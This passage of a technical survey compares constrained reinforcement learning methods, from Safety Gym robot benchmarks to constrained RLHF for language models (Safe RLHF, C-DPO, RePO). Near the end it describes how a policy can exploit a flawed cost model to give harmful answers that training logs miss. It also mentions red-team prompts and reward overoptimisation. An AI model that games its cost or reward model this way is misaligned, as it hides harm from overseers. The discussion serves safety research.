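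Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite in 2023 as Safety-Gymnasium, partly because the software that connected Safety Gym to its physics simulator had received no updates since 2021. They added a racing car, an ant-like robot and several tasks. In the velocity tasks, a robot earns reward by running fast but must obey a speed limit. In the circle tasks, the most rewarding path leaves the permitted area. In other tasks, a robot incurs costs by entering marked zones, touching pillars or displacing fragile vases. They also adjusted the Point and Car robots, which shook excessively, so scores from the two suites are not strictly comparable even when a task has the same name. They published two code bases, SafePO, which contains 16 algorithms, and OmniSafe, which other researchers often use for PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version.

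Most papers report return and cost averaged over the end of training. OpenAI intended Safety Gym for agents that respect constraints while they learn, so cost during training should be measured too. The two measures can rank agents differently. Suppose two agents each train for 35,000 episodes with a cost limit of 25. One has a cost of 60 in the first 10% of episodes and 20 afterwards, while the other has a cost of 27 throughout. Only the first agent ends within the limit, but its total excess over the limit is 35 × 3,500 = 122,500, compared with 2 × 35,000 = 70,000 for the other. The final cost matters more if training takes place in a simulator, but the excess may matter more if it takes place on a real machine.

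### CPO and the Lagrangian methods

OpenAI favoured Lagrangian methods over CPO in its announcement. Ji and colleagues later reran OpenAI's published code for these baselines with at least three random seeds. Besides PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, the code includes TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a running multiplier with the same kind of trust-region step as CPO. Each cell below gives the return as a share of unconstrained PPO's, followed by the cost as a multiple of the limit of 25.

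| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 0.34 / 3.65 | 0.02 / 0.78 | 0.02 / 0.67 |
| Car, goals | 0.94 / 2.49 | 0.72 / 1.04 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Point, buttons | 0.70 / 3.01 | 0.21 / 0.92 | 0.17 / 0.96 |
| Point, goals | 0.81 / 1.99 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.66 / 0.77 |

CPO's final cost was two to almost four times its limit on all four navigation tasks. Its higher returns don't count in its favour, because the agent earned them by causing more harm than the limit allows. The comparison with TRPO-Lagrangian is the most informative, because both methods take trust-region steps but only TRPO-Lagrangian accumulates past violations. It suggests that CPO repeatedly predicted too low a cost, an error that a running multiplier corrects.

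CPO's failure largely disappears on the velocity tasks. Its final cost was below 1.2 times the limit on five of the six tasks, and its worst result, 1.85 times the limit on a two-legged walker, was not much worse than TRPO-Lagrangian's 1.67 on a swimming robot. Navigation tasks change the layout at random, which probably makes a new policy's cost harder to predict from one batch.

Two papers can also report different results for the same algorithm because their code differs. With SafePO's version of CPO, costs on the four navigation tasks were between 1.10 and 1.75 times the limit. On the task where Point presses buttons, three implementations of CPO achieved 0.70, 0.12 and 0.03 of PPO's return.

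### The Safety-Gymnasium results

On the velocity tasks, Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% compared with PPO, for a 45% loss of reward. But averaged over the six tasks in their results, unconstrained PPO had almost 30 times the permitted cost, so any method that merely met the limit would have cut it by about 97%. By the same calculation, CPO cut cost by 98% for a 46% loss of reward. Both methods work on these tasks, with little difference between their results.

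Averages over tasks can also hide failures. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost averaged 0.98 times the limit across the velocity tasks but was 2.38 times the limit on the humanoid robot.

Ji and colleagues sorted episode costs during training into bands from "Strongly Safe" to "Strongly Unsafe". PPO-Lagrangian had more episodes in both extreme bands than CPO, so its cost swung more widely around the limit. The PID version reached the strongly unsafe band less often than plain PPO-Lagrangian, with similar returns. This agrees with the argument that a proportional term damps the swings.

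The final costs are less favourable to PID. On the 20 navigation tasks, plain PPO-Lagrangian ended above the limit on six and PID on 11. Their mean costs were 0.84 and 1.20 times the limit, respectively. The two findings are compatible because a controller can avoid the worst excesses during training and still end slightly above the limit on many tasks. Whether PID is safer therefore depends on whether cost is measured during training or at the end.

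A method can meet the cost limit but earn far less reward than an unconstrained one. When the Car robot had to press buttons, PPO-Lagrangian kept its cost at 0.47 times the limit but earned only 1% of PPO's return. In tests where several agents each control part of one robot, the Lagrangian method had almost no cost on six of the seven reported tasks, with returns between 28% and 60% of the unconstrained method's. It might have earned more reward by using more of the allowed cost.

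Ji and colleagues summarise such results by dividing mean return by mean cost, a common practice that makes the results harder to interpret. If return is measured as a fraction of PPO's and cost as a fraction of the limit, a policy with half of PPO's return at half the permitted cost scores 1.0, while one with 80% of the return exactly at the limit scores only 0.8. The second policy is the better solution to the constrained problem, because reducing cost below the limit has no value there.

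They also divide each return by PPO's, which assumes that PPO learned the task well. On the task where Point pushes a box, RCPO earned 5.3 times PPO's return while staying within the cost limit. A constraint cannot raise the best attainable return, so PPO must have found a poor policy, and a ratio of 1 is a low standard on that task.

### Return-cost frontiers

A single cost limit shows only one point on the tradeoff. Spoor and colleagues mapped much more of it in a study revised in March 2026, using four navigation tasks with the Point robot and four velocity tasks. Besides the 2,000 runs at 25 multipliers described earlier, they trained policies with a fixed multiplier, the plain gradient update and a PID update, each at two cost limits per task. With ten seeds per setting, the total was 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs, which took about 57,000 hours of processor time. Each run lasted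 35 million steps, and the results are averages over the final 5% of each run.

The frontier's shape depends on the task. On the circle task, return falls steeply when the permitted cost drops below about 20 but changes little above that. On the button task, the slope is fairly even. For a one-legged hopping robot, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The same cost limit can therefore reduce return a lot on one task and very little on another.

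The hopper's curve also shows that these frontiers describe what PPO learned rather than the best attainable return at each limit. The best attainable return is a concave function of the limit, so its slope can't increase as the limit rises. Spoor and colleagues found further evidence in a preliminary test on the circle task, where PPO-Lagrangian had a better frontier than the off-policy SAC-Lag.

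Every run, including those with a fixed multiplier, rescaled the cost gradient by the ratio of gradient lengths, as Stooke and colleagues had done, so the actual weight on cost changed even when λ stayed fixed. With this rescaling, the right λ is in theory 1, but the best multipliers at limits of 10 and 25 ranged from 0.73 to 7.95, perhaps because noise affected the measured lengths or because the policies had not settled. The fixed-multiplier runs therefore don't test the simplest baseline, which subtracts the same penalty for each unit of cost throughout training.

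No update rule was best in every case. Among methods whose average cost stayed within the limit, the gradient update had the highest return in seven of the 16 combinations of task and limit, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining combination, all three exceeded the limit. Changing the limit could reverse the order. On the navigation tasks, the gradient update was best in three of four comparisons at a limit of 10, and PID was best in three of four at 25.

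These counts make small differences look decisive. When the Point robot pushed a box, the gradient update counted as a failure because its mean cost was 25.35 and the limit was 25. The standard deviation over ten seeds was 2.37, so the standard error of the mean is about 0.75, larger than the 0.35 violation.

The average cost can also stay within the limit when individual runs far exceed it, which matters because a deployed policy comes from a single run. On the running robot HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 400, the fixed multiplier had the highest return and a mean cost of 284, but the standard deviation was 428. If every run had cost between 0 and 400, the standard deviation could not have been much above 190, so some runs must have exceeded the limit. The figures are close to what would result if three of the ten runs cost nearly 1,000 and the others almost nothing.

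### How weak was the PID setting?

The most striking result against PID comes from SafetyPointGoal1, the task in which Point drives to a series of goals among hazards.

| Multiplier | Return at limit 10 | Cost at limit 10 | Return at limit 25 | Cost at limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5.80 | 8.49 | 23.80 | 25.48 |
| Gradient update | 6.62 | 9.06 | 22.83 | 25.52 |
| PID | 22.34 | 27.47 | 24.73 | 30.84 |

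At a cost limit of 10, the gradient update met the limit, while PID ended at almost three times the permitted cost. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, with proportional and integral gains of 10⁻⁴ and no derivative term. The gradient update's step size was 0.035, 350 times PID's integral gain. These settings may explain why the result seems to contradict the experiments of Stooke and colleagues, in which a proportional term reduced violations during training.

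At a cost of 27.5, the violation is 17.5, so the proportional term contributes less than 0.002 to the multiplier. In practice, this PID controller is the plain update with a very small step. The smallest nonzero proportional gain that Stooke and colleagues tested was 0.25, which is 2,500 times larger than the gain used here. Even if a difference in how the groups scaled cost accounted for a factor of ten, a 250-fold gap would remain.

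We can estimate how quickly each rule could raise λ from its starting value of 1 to 4.67, the best fixed multiplier for this limit. If λ changes once per epoch and the violation is 17.5, the gradient formula adds about 0.61 each time and reaches 4.67 in about six epochs. PID's integral term adds 0.00175 each time, so it would need about 2,100 epochs, but training lasted only 1,750 epochs of 20,000 steps. Since the cost was still far above the limit when training stopped, PID's multiplier was still rising.

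The results on other tasks mostly fit this explanation. At a limit of 25, the best fixed multipliers for the circle and push tasks were 0.80 and 0.73, close to the starting value, and on both tasks PID had the highest return of the methods that stayed within the limit. At a limit of 10, the best fixed multipliers for the goal and button tasks were 4.67 and 7.95, and PID exceeded its limit by the largest percentages on these two tasks. The button task at a limit of 25 is an exception, because its best fixed multiplier was 4.33 but PID still ended within the limit, at a cost of 24.85.

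A slow multiplier may not explain everything. Under the same assumptions, λ would have reached about 4 by the end of the run, yet a fixed multiplier of only 2.31 brought the cost down to 25.5. Perhaps a policy that learns to collect reward under a weak penalty is slow to change later, or the ratio of gradient lengths developed differently. A rerun with larger gains would help settle this.

The conflict with the earlier PID result is small because the two studies tested different things. Stooke and colleagues varied the gains and measured excess cost throughout training, while Spoor and colleagues tested one weak setting and measured the final cost. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that a broader search would be more informative, but say their setting is the one most commonly used in practice. If so, many users should check whether their multiplier has time to reach the required value.

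Zhang and colleagues state that PID frequently fails to beat the plain update, but they cite an earlier version of this same study for it, so their statement is not independent evidence. Their experiments used an off-policy method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds. PID partly damped the oscillation but often reduced return. They list a single set of hyperparameters and no search over PID's gains, so the lower return may again be due to those hyperparameters.

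### Comparisons that tune the baseline

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much tuning can change a Lagrangian baseline. The agent crosses a simulated city, avoiding pedestrians and, on the larger of two maps, a military zone. Each of its four extended actions drives it to the next intersection in one direction. Ascari and colleagues tested the Lagrangian baseline with four cost limits and four multiplier step sizes, using three seeds for each combination. They then compared the selected settings with their own method over ten seeds, counting all violations during 500,000 training steps.

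On the larger map, the step size had far more influence than the limit. These are the results at a limit of 0:

| Multiplier step | Mean return | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 | 817 |
| 0.02 | 0.405 | 638 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 370 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 | 206 |

The returns are very close to what we would expect if three, two, one and none of the three seeds, respectively, learned to reach the goal. With a step of 0.01, raising the limit from 0 to 0.3 increased the violations only from 817 to 835. Ascari and colleagues chose the setting with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. The setting with the fewest violations overall produced an agent that never completed it.

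They also tried six fixed penalties between 0.1 and 1 per violation. The agent didn't solve the larger map with any of them, but it did with no penalty. A penalty below 0.1 might therefore have worked, so the range was probably too narrow to rule out fixed penalties.

The paper's new method learns the probability that each extended action will finish safely, and makes the agent less likely to choose risky ones. When it learned these probabilities during training, it had 83% fewer violations than the tuned Lagrangian baseline on the larger map and 80% fewer on the smaller one. Tuning the baseline makes the comparison fairer, but the new method still receives correct safety rules and noise-free sensor readings, while the Lagrangian agent has to learn from violations.

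By contrast, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, tuned their own method but do not report tuning PPO-Lagrangian. The task is to control a hybrid vehicle so that its battery ends a trip within a narrow range of charge. Late in training, their method achieved this in 75.4% of episodes, averaged over four seeds, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian, averaged over three.

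Rownak and colleagues' tuning results make this 48-point lead difficult to interpret. With one seed, raising the cap on the penalty weight from 100 to 350 increased their method's success rate by 40 points, from 39.8% to 79.7%, and a cap of 1,000 lowered it to 49.2%. They also included the seed they used for tuning among the four in the final average. PPO-Lagrangian may well be worse at this task, since the constraint applies only at the last of 3,605 steps, but we can't tell by how much because the baseline wasn't tuned.

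### A protocol for judging a claim

A claim that one method is better should hold at several limits, including one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter. For the Point robot, Spoor and colleagues recommend limits of 15 and 40 on the goal task, 20 and 150 on the circle task, 50 and 150 on the button task, and 10 and 50 on the push task. For the velocity tasks, they recommend 5 and 400, plus 200 for the hopper. They don't recommend the customary 25 for any of these tasks. It also helps to check that the task is possible at the chosen limit. On the button task with a limit of 10, the fixed multiplier and the gradient update earned returns of 0.28 and 0.47, so comparing them gives almost no evidence about which method does the task better.

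The baselines should include a fixed penalty, and every method should get a similar number of tuning runs. If the best setting lies at the edge of the search range, researchers should extend the range. They should choose settings on one group of seeds and report results on another. The fairest way to compare returns is at the same measured cost. If a new method earns a return of 20 at a cost of 15, that return should exceed the best return a fixed penalty achieves at a cost of 15, even if both methods were given a limit of 25.

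Published results should include each seed's cost and return alongside the averages, and the number of seeds that exceeded the limit. Three seeds are too few to rule out frequent failures. If 20% of trained policies violate the limit, three seeds will still all pass 51% of the time, compared with 11% for ten seeds. Even the gradient update, with a mean cost of 9.06 on the goal task and a standard deviation of 2.46, would exceed the limit of 10 in about a third of runs if costs were normally distributed. For 95% of runs to stay below 10, the mean would have to be about 6. Training with a tighter limit can achieve this, but the results should then include how much return was lost.

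Finally, researchers should report the total cost over training alongside return. They should count violations if each one does damage, but summing each batch's cost above the limit is a better measure of how well the method kept to that limit. An agent that stands still would do well on either measure, so the comparison should include one as a baseline.

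## Safe RLHF and constrained training of single responses

No simple rule can decide whether a written answer is harmful, so constrained training of a language model needs a cost learned from human judgements. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe *Safe RLHF* as the first work to combine constrained reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and PPO trains the language model to write responses with a high predicted reward. The language model is the policy. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete response. Safe RLHF adds a cost model, a cost limit and a multiplier. Its 2023 experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards,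 but many later papers still use the method as a baseline and reuse its data.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the request better and a refusal is safer. An annotator who can give only one overall preference has to weigh helpfulness against harm. In Safe RLHF, annotators judge the two separately. They first mark each response as safe or unsafe, and a response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm. They then rank pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each prompt had 3 to 6 different responses, or 3 to 15 pairs.

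Annotators agreed with each other somewhat more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately: 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. When Dai and colleagues ran ordinary RLHF on the overall preferences, the model became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

### A cost model with a meaningful zero

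The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer response w to response l is

σ(R(w) − R(l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A difference of 2 means a probability of 88%. Training adjusts R to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. Adding 100 to every score would not change these probabilities, because the formula contains only differences. This is harmless for a reward, since PPO also needs only differences between responses. But a cost has to be compared with a limit, so its absolute level matters.

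Safe RLHF fixes the level with the safe/unsafe labels. Let s be +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one, and let w now be the more harmful response of the pair. The cost model C minimises the average over pairs of

−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w·C(w)) − log σ(s_l·C(l)).

The first term ranks the two responses. The other two, the label terms, push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms as comparisons with an imaginary response on the border between safe and harmful, whose cost is zero. With the label terms alone, a cost of 2 would mean an 88% chance that the response is harmful, and a cost of −3 would mean a 5% chance. The ranking term distorts these probabilities somewhat.

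In the first round of training, the cost model classified 95.62% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe. Its accuracy was lower in the next two rounds, at 84.54% and 85.88%, probably because the researchers had added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It ranked pairs correctly 74% to 76% of the time. The ranking term appears to help, since using the raw output of a plain safety classifier as the cost improved harmlessness much less.

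### From scores to a policy update

Ideally, every response to every prompt would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit d was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third.

The reward and cost models score only complete responses, so reward and cost are zero at every token except the last. Each token also carries a KL penalty based on k, the logarithm of its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the model from the start of the round. Safe RLHF puts half of this penalty in the reward and half in the cost:

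r̂ = r − (β/2)k and ĉ = c + (β/2)k.

The reason becomes clear after the usual division by 1 + λ:

(r̂ − λĉ)/(1 + λ) = (r − λc)/(1 + λ) − (β/2)k.

The weight on the KL penalty stays at β/2, which was 0.05, whatever λ is. If the whole penalty were in the reward, its weight would be β/(1 + λ), which falls from 0.1 at λ = 0 to 0.01 at λ = 9. The model could then drift furthest from its starting point when training puts the most weight on reducing cost.

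Separate critics for reward and cost are used to estimate how much each token contributes to the final scores. Suppose the predicted cost of a response is −1 until the model writes a word that commits it to giving instructions, and then jumps to 3. The one-step estimate gives that word a cost advantage of about 4, even though the actual cost is computed hundreds of tokens later.

The printed formula for the policy update wrongly takes the smaller of PPO's clipped and unclipped values for cost as well as for reward. As a result, the cost term does not correct a high-cost token whose probability has already risen by more than 10% (the clip range used here). A reimplementation can avoid this by taking the larger value for cost, which is the cautious choice and the one used in CSPO, or by combining the reward and cost advantages before clipping.

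The multiplier follows

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(average cost − d),

where the average cost is a moving average of the cost model's outputs and α is a learning rate. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes the speed of the update depend on λ. For small steps, λ changes by about αλ² times the violation. With α = 0.04, as in the later rounds, and an average cost that stays 2 above the limit, λ would rise from 1 to 4 in ten updates and to 16 in thirteen. Starting from 0.1, it would need more than 110 updates just to reach 1. So this rule reacts slowly after a long safe period and can run away during a long violation.

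### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions, and ran the procedure three times. In each round, they collected new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then updated the policy. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model and added the prompts that worked to the prompt set. These included prompts that asked the model to play a role or to give the advantages of something harmful. They called the resulting models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

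Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs, and Dai and colleagues converted the results to Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The last column of the table shows the expected win rate against Alpaca-7B for each Elo gain, calculated on the usual Elo scale.

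| Judge and criterion | Elo gain of Beaver-v3 | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, helpfulness | 363.86 | 89% |
| Humans, harmlessness | 237.98 | 80% |
| GPT-4, helpfulness | 244.91 | 80% |
| GPT-4, harmlessness | 268.31 | 82% |

A fall from 53% to 2% is too large to be noise, but the paper does not state how many prompts were in the evaluation set, so the precision of the 2.45% figure is unknown. With 500 prompts, the 95% interval would run from about 1.4% to 4.2%. The prompts covered the same 14 categories that guided the training labels, and some came from the same rounds of attacks, so the rate for new kinds of attack could be higher. The fall reflects three rounds of new data as well as the constraint.

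### Adaptive and fixed weights on cost

To test the multiplier, Dai and colleagues replaced it with a fixed weight ν and trained on R − νC. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4 to compare each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but the improvements were smaller than Safe RLHF's.

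This result needs explaining because, with a KL penalty, the best policy for the right fixed weight is also the best policy for the constrained problem. An adaptive λ should therefore help to find a point on the frontier, not to get beyond it. The best weight may lie between the values tested. The fixed-weight formula also does not divide by 1 + ν, so a weight of 100 makes the scores much larger relative to the KL penalty. The comparison may therefore have changed the relative strength of the KL penalty as well as whether the weight adapts. A cleaner test would freeze λ at its final value and rerun the same code. The experiment is good evidence that adapting λ avoids a search for the right weight, but weaker evidence that it produces a better model.

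### Limits on the rewards themselves

Safe RLHF limits cost but still maximises the reward model's score, which only approximates what people want. Beyond some point, higher scores go with worse answers. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists it among the central concerns of RLHF. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to stop optimising each reward once it stops being useful.

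Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched the real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they used an evaluation score that averaged other automatic measures of text quality and diversity. When the model trained on either reward alone, this score first rose and then fell. They call the turning point the proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of reward values differed from the two separate turning points, so they fitted a surface to the results and used its peak.

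The most successful version kept the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2, subject to each reward equaling its proxy point. Its multipliers could range from −1 to 1. A negative multiplier pushes a reward back down after it has passed its proxy point, which an ordinary non-negative multiplier cannot do. A second version required each reward to be at least its proxy point and performed slightly worse. Over five seeds, both versions achieved better evaluation scores than PPO with fixed weights, although PPO's weights were the best from ten tuning runs, the same number the constrained methods needed to find the proxy points. In training runs three times as long, with three seeds, the equality version was also more stable than PPO.

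The targets had to be fairly accurate. With targets 10% too high, the model overoptimised again, and with targets 10% too low, it improved quickly but levelled off at a lower score. Moskovitz and colleagues used the rewards actually received to update the multipliers, because the critic's early estimates were too poor. They also kept momentum low, because otherwise the multipliers stayed high for too long after a constraint had been met, which is the delay that Adam's moving average would be expected to cause.

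The method needs some access to the true objective to find its targets, and the experiment used no human ratings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a learned reward model, using a stronger "gold" model to help find the target. For a real assistant, the equivalent would be to pause training periodically and ask people to rate new answers.

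### Fewer models to train

Safe RLHF takes a lot of compute and memory because it trains a reward model, a cost model, two critics and the policy, and also keeps a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL penalty. Dropping the critics, as GRPO does, saves memory. So does direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use reinforcement learning.

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which each reference probability is multiplied by exp(R/β) and rescaled. Solving it for the reward gives

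R(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so one can substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. In a constrained problem, the policy should optimize R − λC, but no annotator has ranked responses by that combination.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) introduces *constrained DPO* (C-DPO), which solves this by relabelling. It scores every response with a reward model (R) and a cost model (C), generates new preferences from R − λC, runs DPO on them, measures the cost of the resulting policy and adjusts λ. This removes the critics but keeps both scoring models.

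Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, remove the scoring models too. Write g(y) for β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Under the best policy for R − λC, the costs of two responses satisfy

C(w) − C(l) = [R(w) − R(l) − g(w) + g(l)]/λ.

An ordinary DPO model trained on the helpfulness labels supplies R(w) − R(l). The formula then turns each harmlessness label into a training signal for the final policy. The method trains only these two models, but it still needs a measure of cost to update λ. In theory, this measure comes from people labeling each new response several times. In practice, Du and colleagues either fix λ or use the already trained cost model from Safe RLHF.

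Du and colleagues also describe an approach by Huang and co-workers that finds λ before training any policy. With a KL penalty, the best value of the Lagrangian at each λ has a closed form. For a cost limit of zero, it is

β times the average over prompts of log E[exp((R − λC)/β)],

where the expectation E is over responses from the reference model. One can therefore sample responses once, find the λ that minimises this expression, and train the policy once. The difficulty is that at β = 0.1, a response whose combined score is 1 higher counts e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much, so a few samples can determine the answer.

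### What the cheaper methods measured

Liu and colleagues sampled 2,000 test prompts and five responses to each, then scored the responses with reward and cost models, following Safe RLHF's evaluation method. The cost limit was 0. The last column below roughly estimates how many responses had a positive cost, and so count as harmful, assuming that costs are normally distributed and that the reported spread is a standard deviation.

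| Model | Mean reward | Mean cost | Spread of cost | Estimated share above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 | 71% |
| DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 | 75% |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 | 13% |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 | 22% |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 | 49% |

Liu and colleagues consider λ = 0.4 the best setting because it gives the highest reward of the settings that meet the cost limit. The comparison with Beaver-v1 is less clear because Beaver-v1 was trained from Alpaca-7B and the other models from the newer Llama-2-7B, so part of the difference in reward may be due to the starting model. Beaver-v1 also had a much lower cost, which makes C-DPO at λ = 1 a fairer comparison. That model scored 2.5 higher than Beaver-v1 on reward and 2.2 higher on cost.

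Du and colleagues compared their method with Beaver-v3 and several DPO variants. On Safe RLHF's test prompts, their models with λ fixed at 2, 3 or 4 did better than almost all the DPO variants but worse than Beaver-v3. Training the λ = 2 model for less than an hour more with an adaptive λ improved the scores considerably, though not to Beaver-v3's level. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their models scored best. Training the fixed-λ models required one 96 GB processor, which is not enough to train Beaver-v3.

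The comparison used the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round as judges. Beaver-v3 was trained against later versions of the same models, which may have favoured it. The adaptive version also used a related cost model to set λ. Human ratings would be needed to establish how much quality is lost by using the less resource-intensive method.

Du and colleagues prove that reward and cost approach their best values as data and iterations increase. But the guarantee is for a policy drawn at random from all the iterations, and its error bound contains the number of possible prompts times the number of possible responses. For text, that product is enormous, so the theorem supports the design but does not establish how safe a particular model will be.

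### Safe answers can offset harmful ones

C-DPO with λ = 0.4 has an average cost just below zero, yet nearly half its responses may be harmful. A limit on average cost allows this because negative costs offset positive ones. If nine responses each have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of 30, the average is −0.6 and the policy meets the limit. If refusals became more cautious, the policy could give an even more harmful answer elsewhere and still meet it.

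*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this safety compensation. Its method, RePO, replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), so safe responses count as zero and cannot offset unsafe ones. In the example, the average rises from −0.6 to 3. RePO requires this rectified average to be zero, which happens only if essentially every response has a cost of zero or less. In the paper's comparison, Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost, did not reach a sufficient level of safety, while RePO came closer.

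Under the stricter constraint, the rectified cost is never negative, so no policy can be strictly below a limit of zero and Slater's condition fails. The plain update can also never lower λ, because it adds a positive amount whenever any response scores above zero and nothing otherwise. With an imperfect cost model, a few false alarms per batch would keep λ rising throughout training. A small positive limit on the average rectified cost, such as 0.1, would let λ fall again.

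Safe RLHF's limit of −3 in the later rounds leaves less room for harmful responses, but safe responses can still offset harmful ones in the average. Another option is to update λ using a yes/no cost, whose average is the share of harmful responses. The policy update could still use the graded cost, which Dai and colleagues found more effective for training.

### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

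Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that adjusting λ makes training unstable and guarantees the limit only on average over iterations. Optimistic updates address the same weakness in theory. Pandit and colleagues instead maximise

J_R − λ·max(0, J_C − d)

with λ fixed, the same kind of exact penalty that P3O uses. Despite the method's name, it does not prevent offsetting, because the maximum is taken after averaging over responses. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety in expectation and not for each sample.

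Their theorem bounds the violation. The best policy for the penalised objective scores at least as well on that objective as the best policy within the limit, so λ times its violation cannot exceed the difference between the two policies' rewards. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, that difference is at most 2R_max, so a penalty of 2R_max/ε limits the violation to ε. The paper states R_max/ε, which is enough only when rewards cannot be negative. With R_max = 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ would have to be 200. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ in practice and do not use R_max, so the theorem does not guarantee this bound for the models they trained.

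A fixed penalty also brings back the kind of switching seen in CRPO. Near the limit, noise in a batch can determine whether the update gives cost no weight or full weight. An adjustable λ avoids this because it can settle at an intermediate value.

Human evaluators preferred the new model to existing baselines in about 60% of comparisons, a gain of about 70 Elo points, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The tests included ordinary prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Since the method also uses a new cost model, the result doesn't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

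### When the cost model is wrong

The new cost model was a response to errors in Safe RLHF's cost model, which Pandit and colleagues report is more sensitive to alarming words than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the response advised calling a locksmith. The old model scored this response 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, which counts as unsafe, and the new model scored it 0.05. Another response, which refused to help with social engineering and called it "dangerous and unethical", scored 0.70 on the old model and 0.35 on the new one.

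Pandit and colleagues trained their model only on safe/unsafe labels and report about 92% agreement with human judgements. They attribute some of the old model's errors to its ranking term. Since k responses give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, they argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's score above zero just because another response is safer.

That count does not match the loss printed in Safe RLHF, which has two label terms for every comparison, however many responses a prompt has. If a safe response with a cost of 0 is paired with a safer one at −1, the comparison pushes the first response's cost up with a strength of σ(−1), or 0.27, while its label pushes it down with a strength of 0.5. With consistent labels, the loss alone therefore does not push the costs of safe responses above zero. The examples of misjudged responses are still valid,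 but limited training data or shortcuts learned by the network are more likely causes.

Pandit and colleagues label a response unsafe if it contains information that could assist misuse, whatever the user's intent, so accurate lock-picking advice for the novelist would count as harmful. Training with a cost function based on these labels may make a model refuse reasonable requests.

Errors of this kind matter more in language models than in robots. In a simulator, the multiplier rises with the measured cost, so it can make up for a critic that underestimates cost. In Safe RLHF, the measured cost also comes from a learned model. If the policy finds harmful responses that the cost model scores low, the average cost falls, λ falls with it, and the training logs show a policy well within its limit. Only information from outside the training loop can reveal the mistake. For this reason, Safe RLHF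 attacked the model between rounds and collected new labels, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts.

Stopping training early is not a reliable safeguard either. *The Perfect Blend* points out that when a model is trained on several tasks, the reward models may have different flaws, so no single stopping point suits them all. Constraining each score is more flexible, but someone still has to find out where each score becomes unreliable.

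Safety labels become less reliable when prompts include images. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Safe RLHF-V* that annotators attended to different parts of a picture and disagreed about whether a response was safe, so the paper grades harm as minor, moderate or severe. The researchers applied Safe RLHF's Lagrangian method to models that read images and text, and added a bound because training had been highly unstable. When performance stopped improving, they often could not tell whether the preference data, the training settings or the constrained method was the cause. They report improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness.

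## Constrained training without a critic

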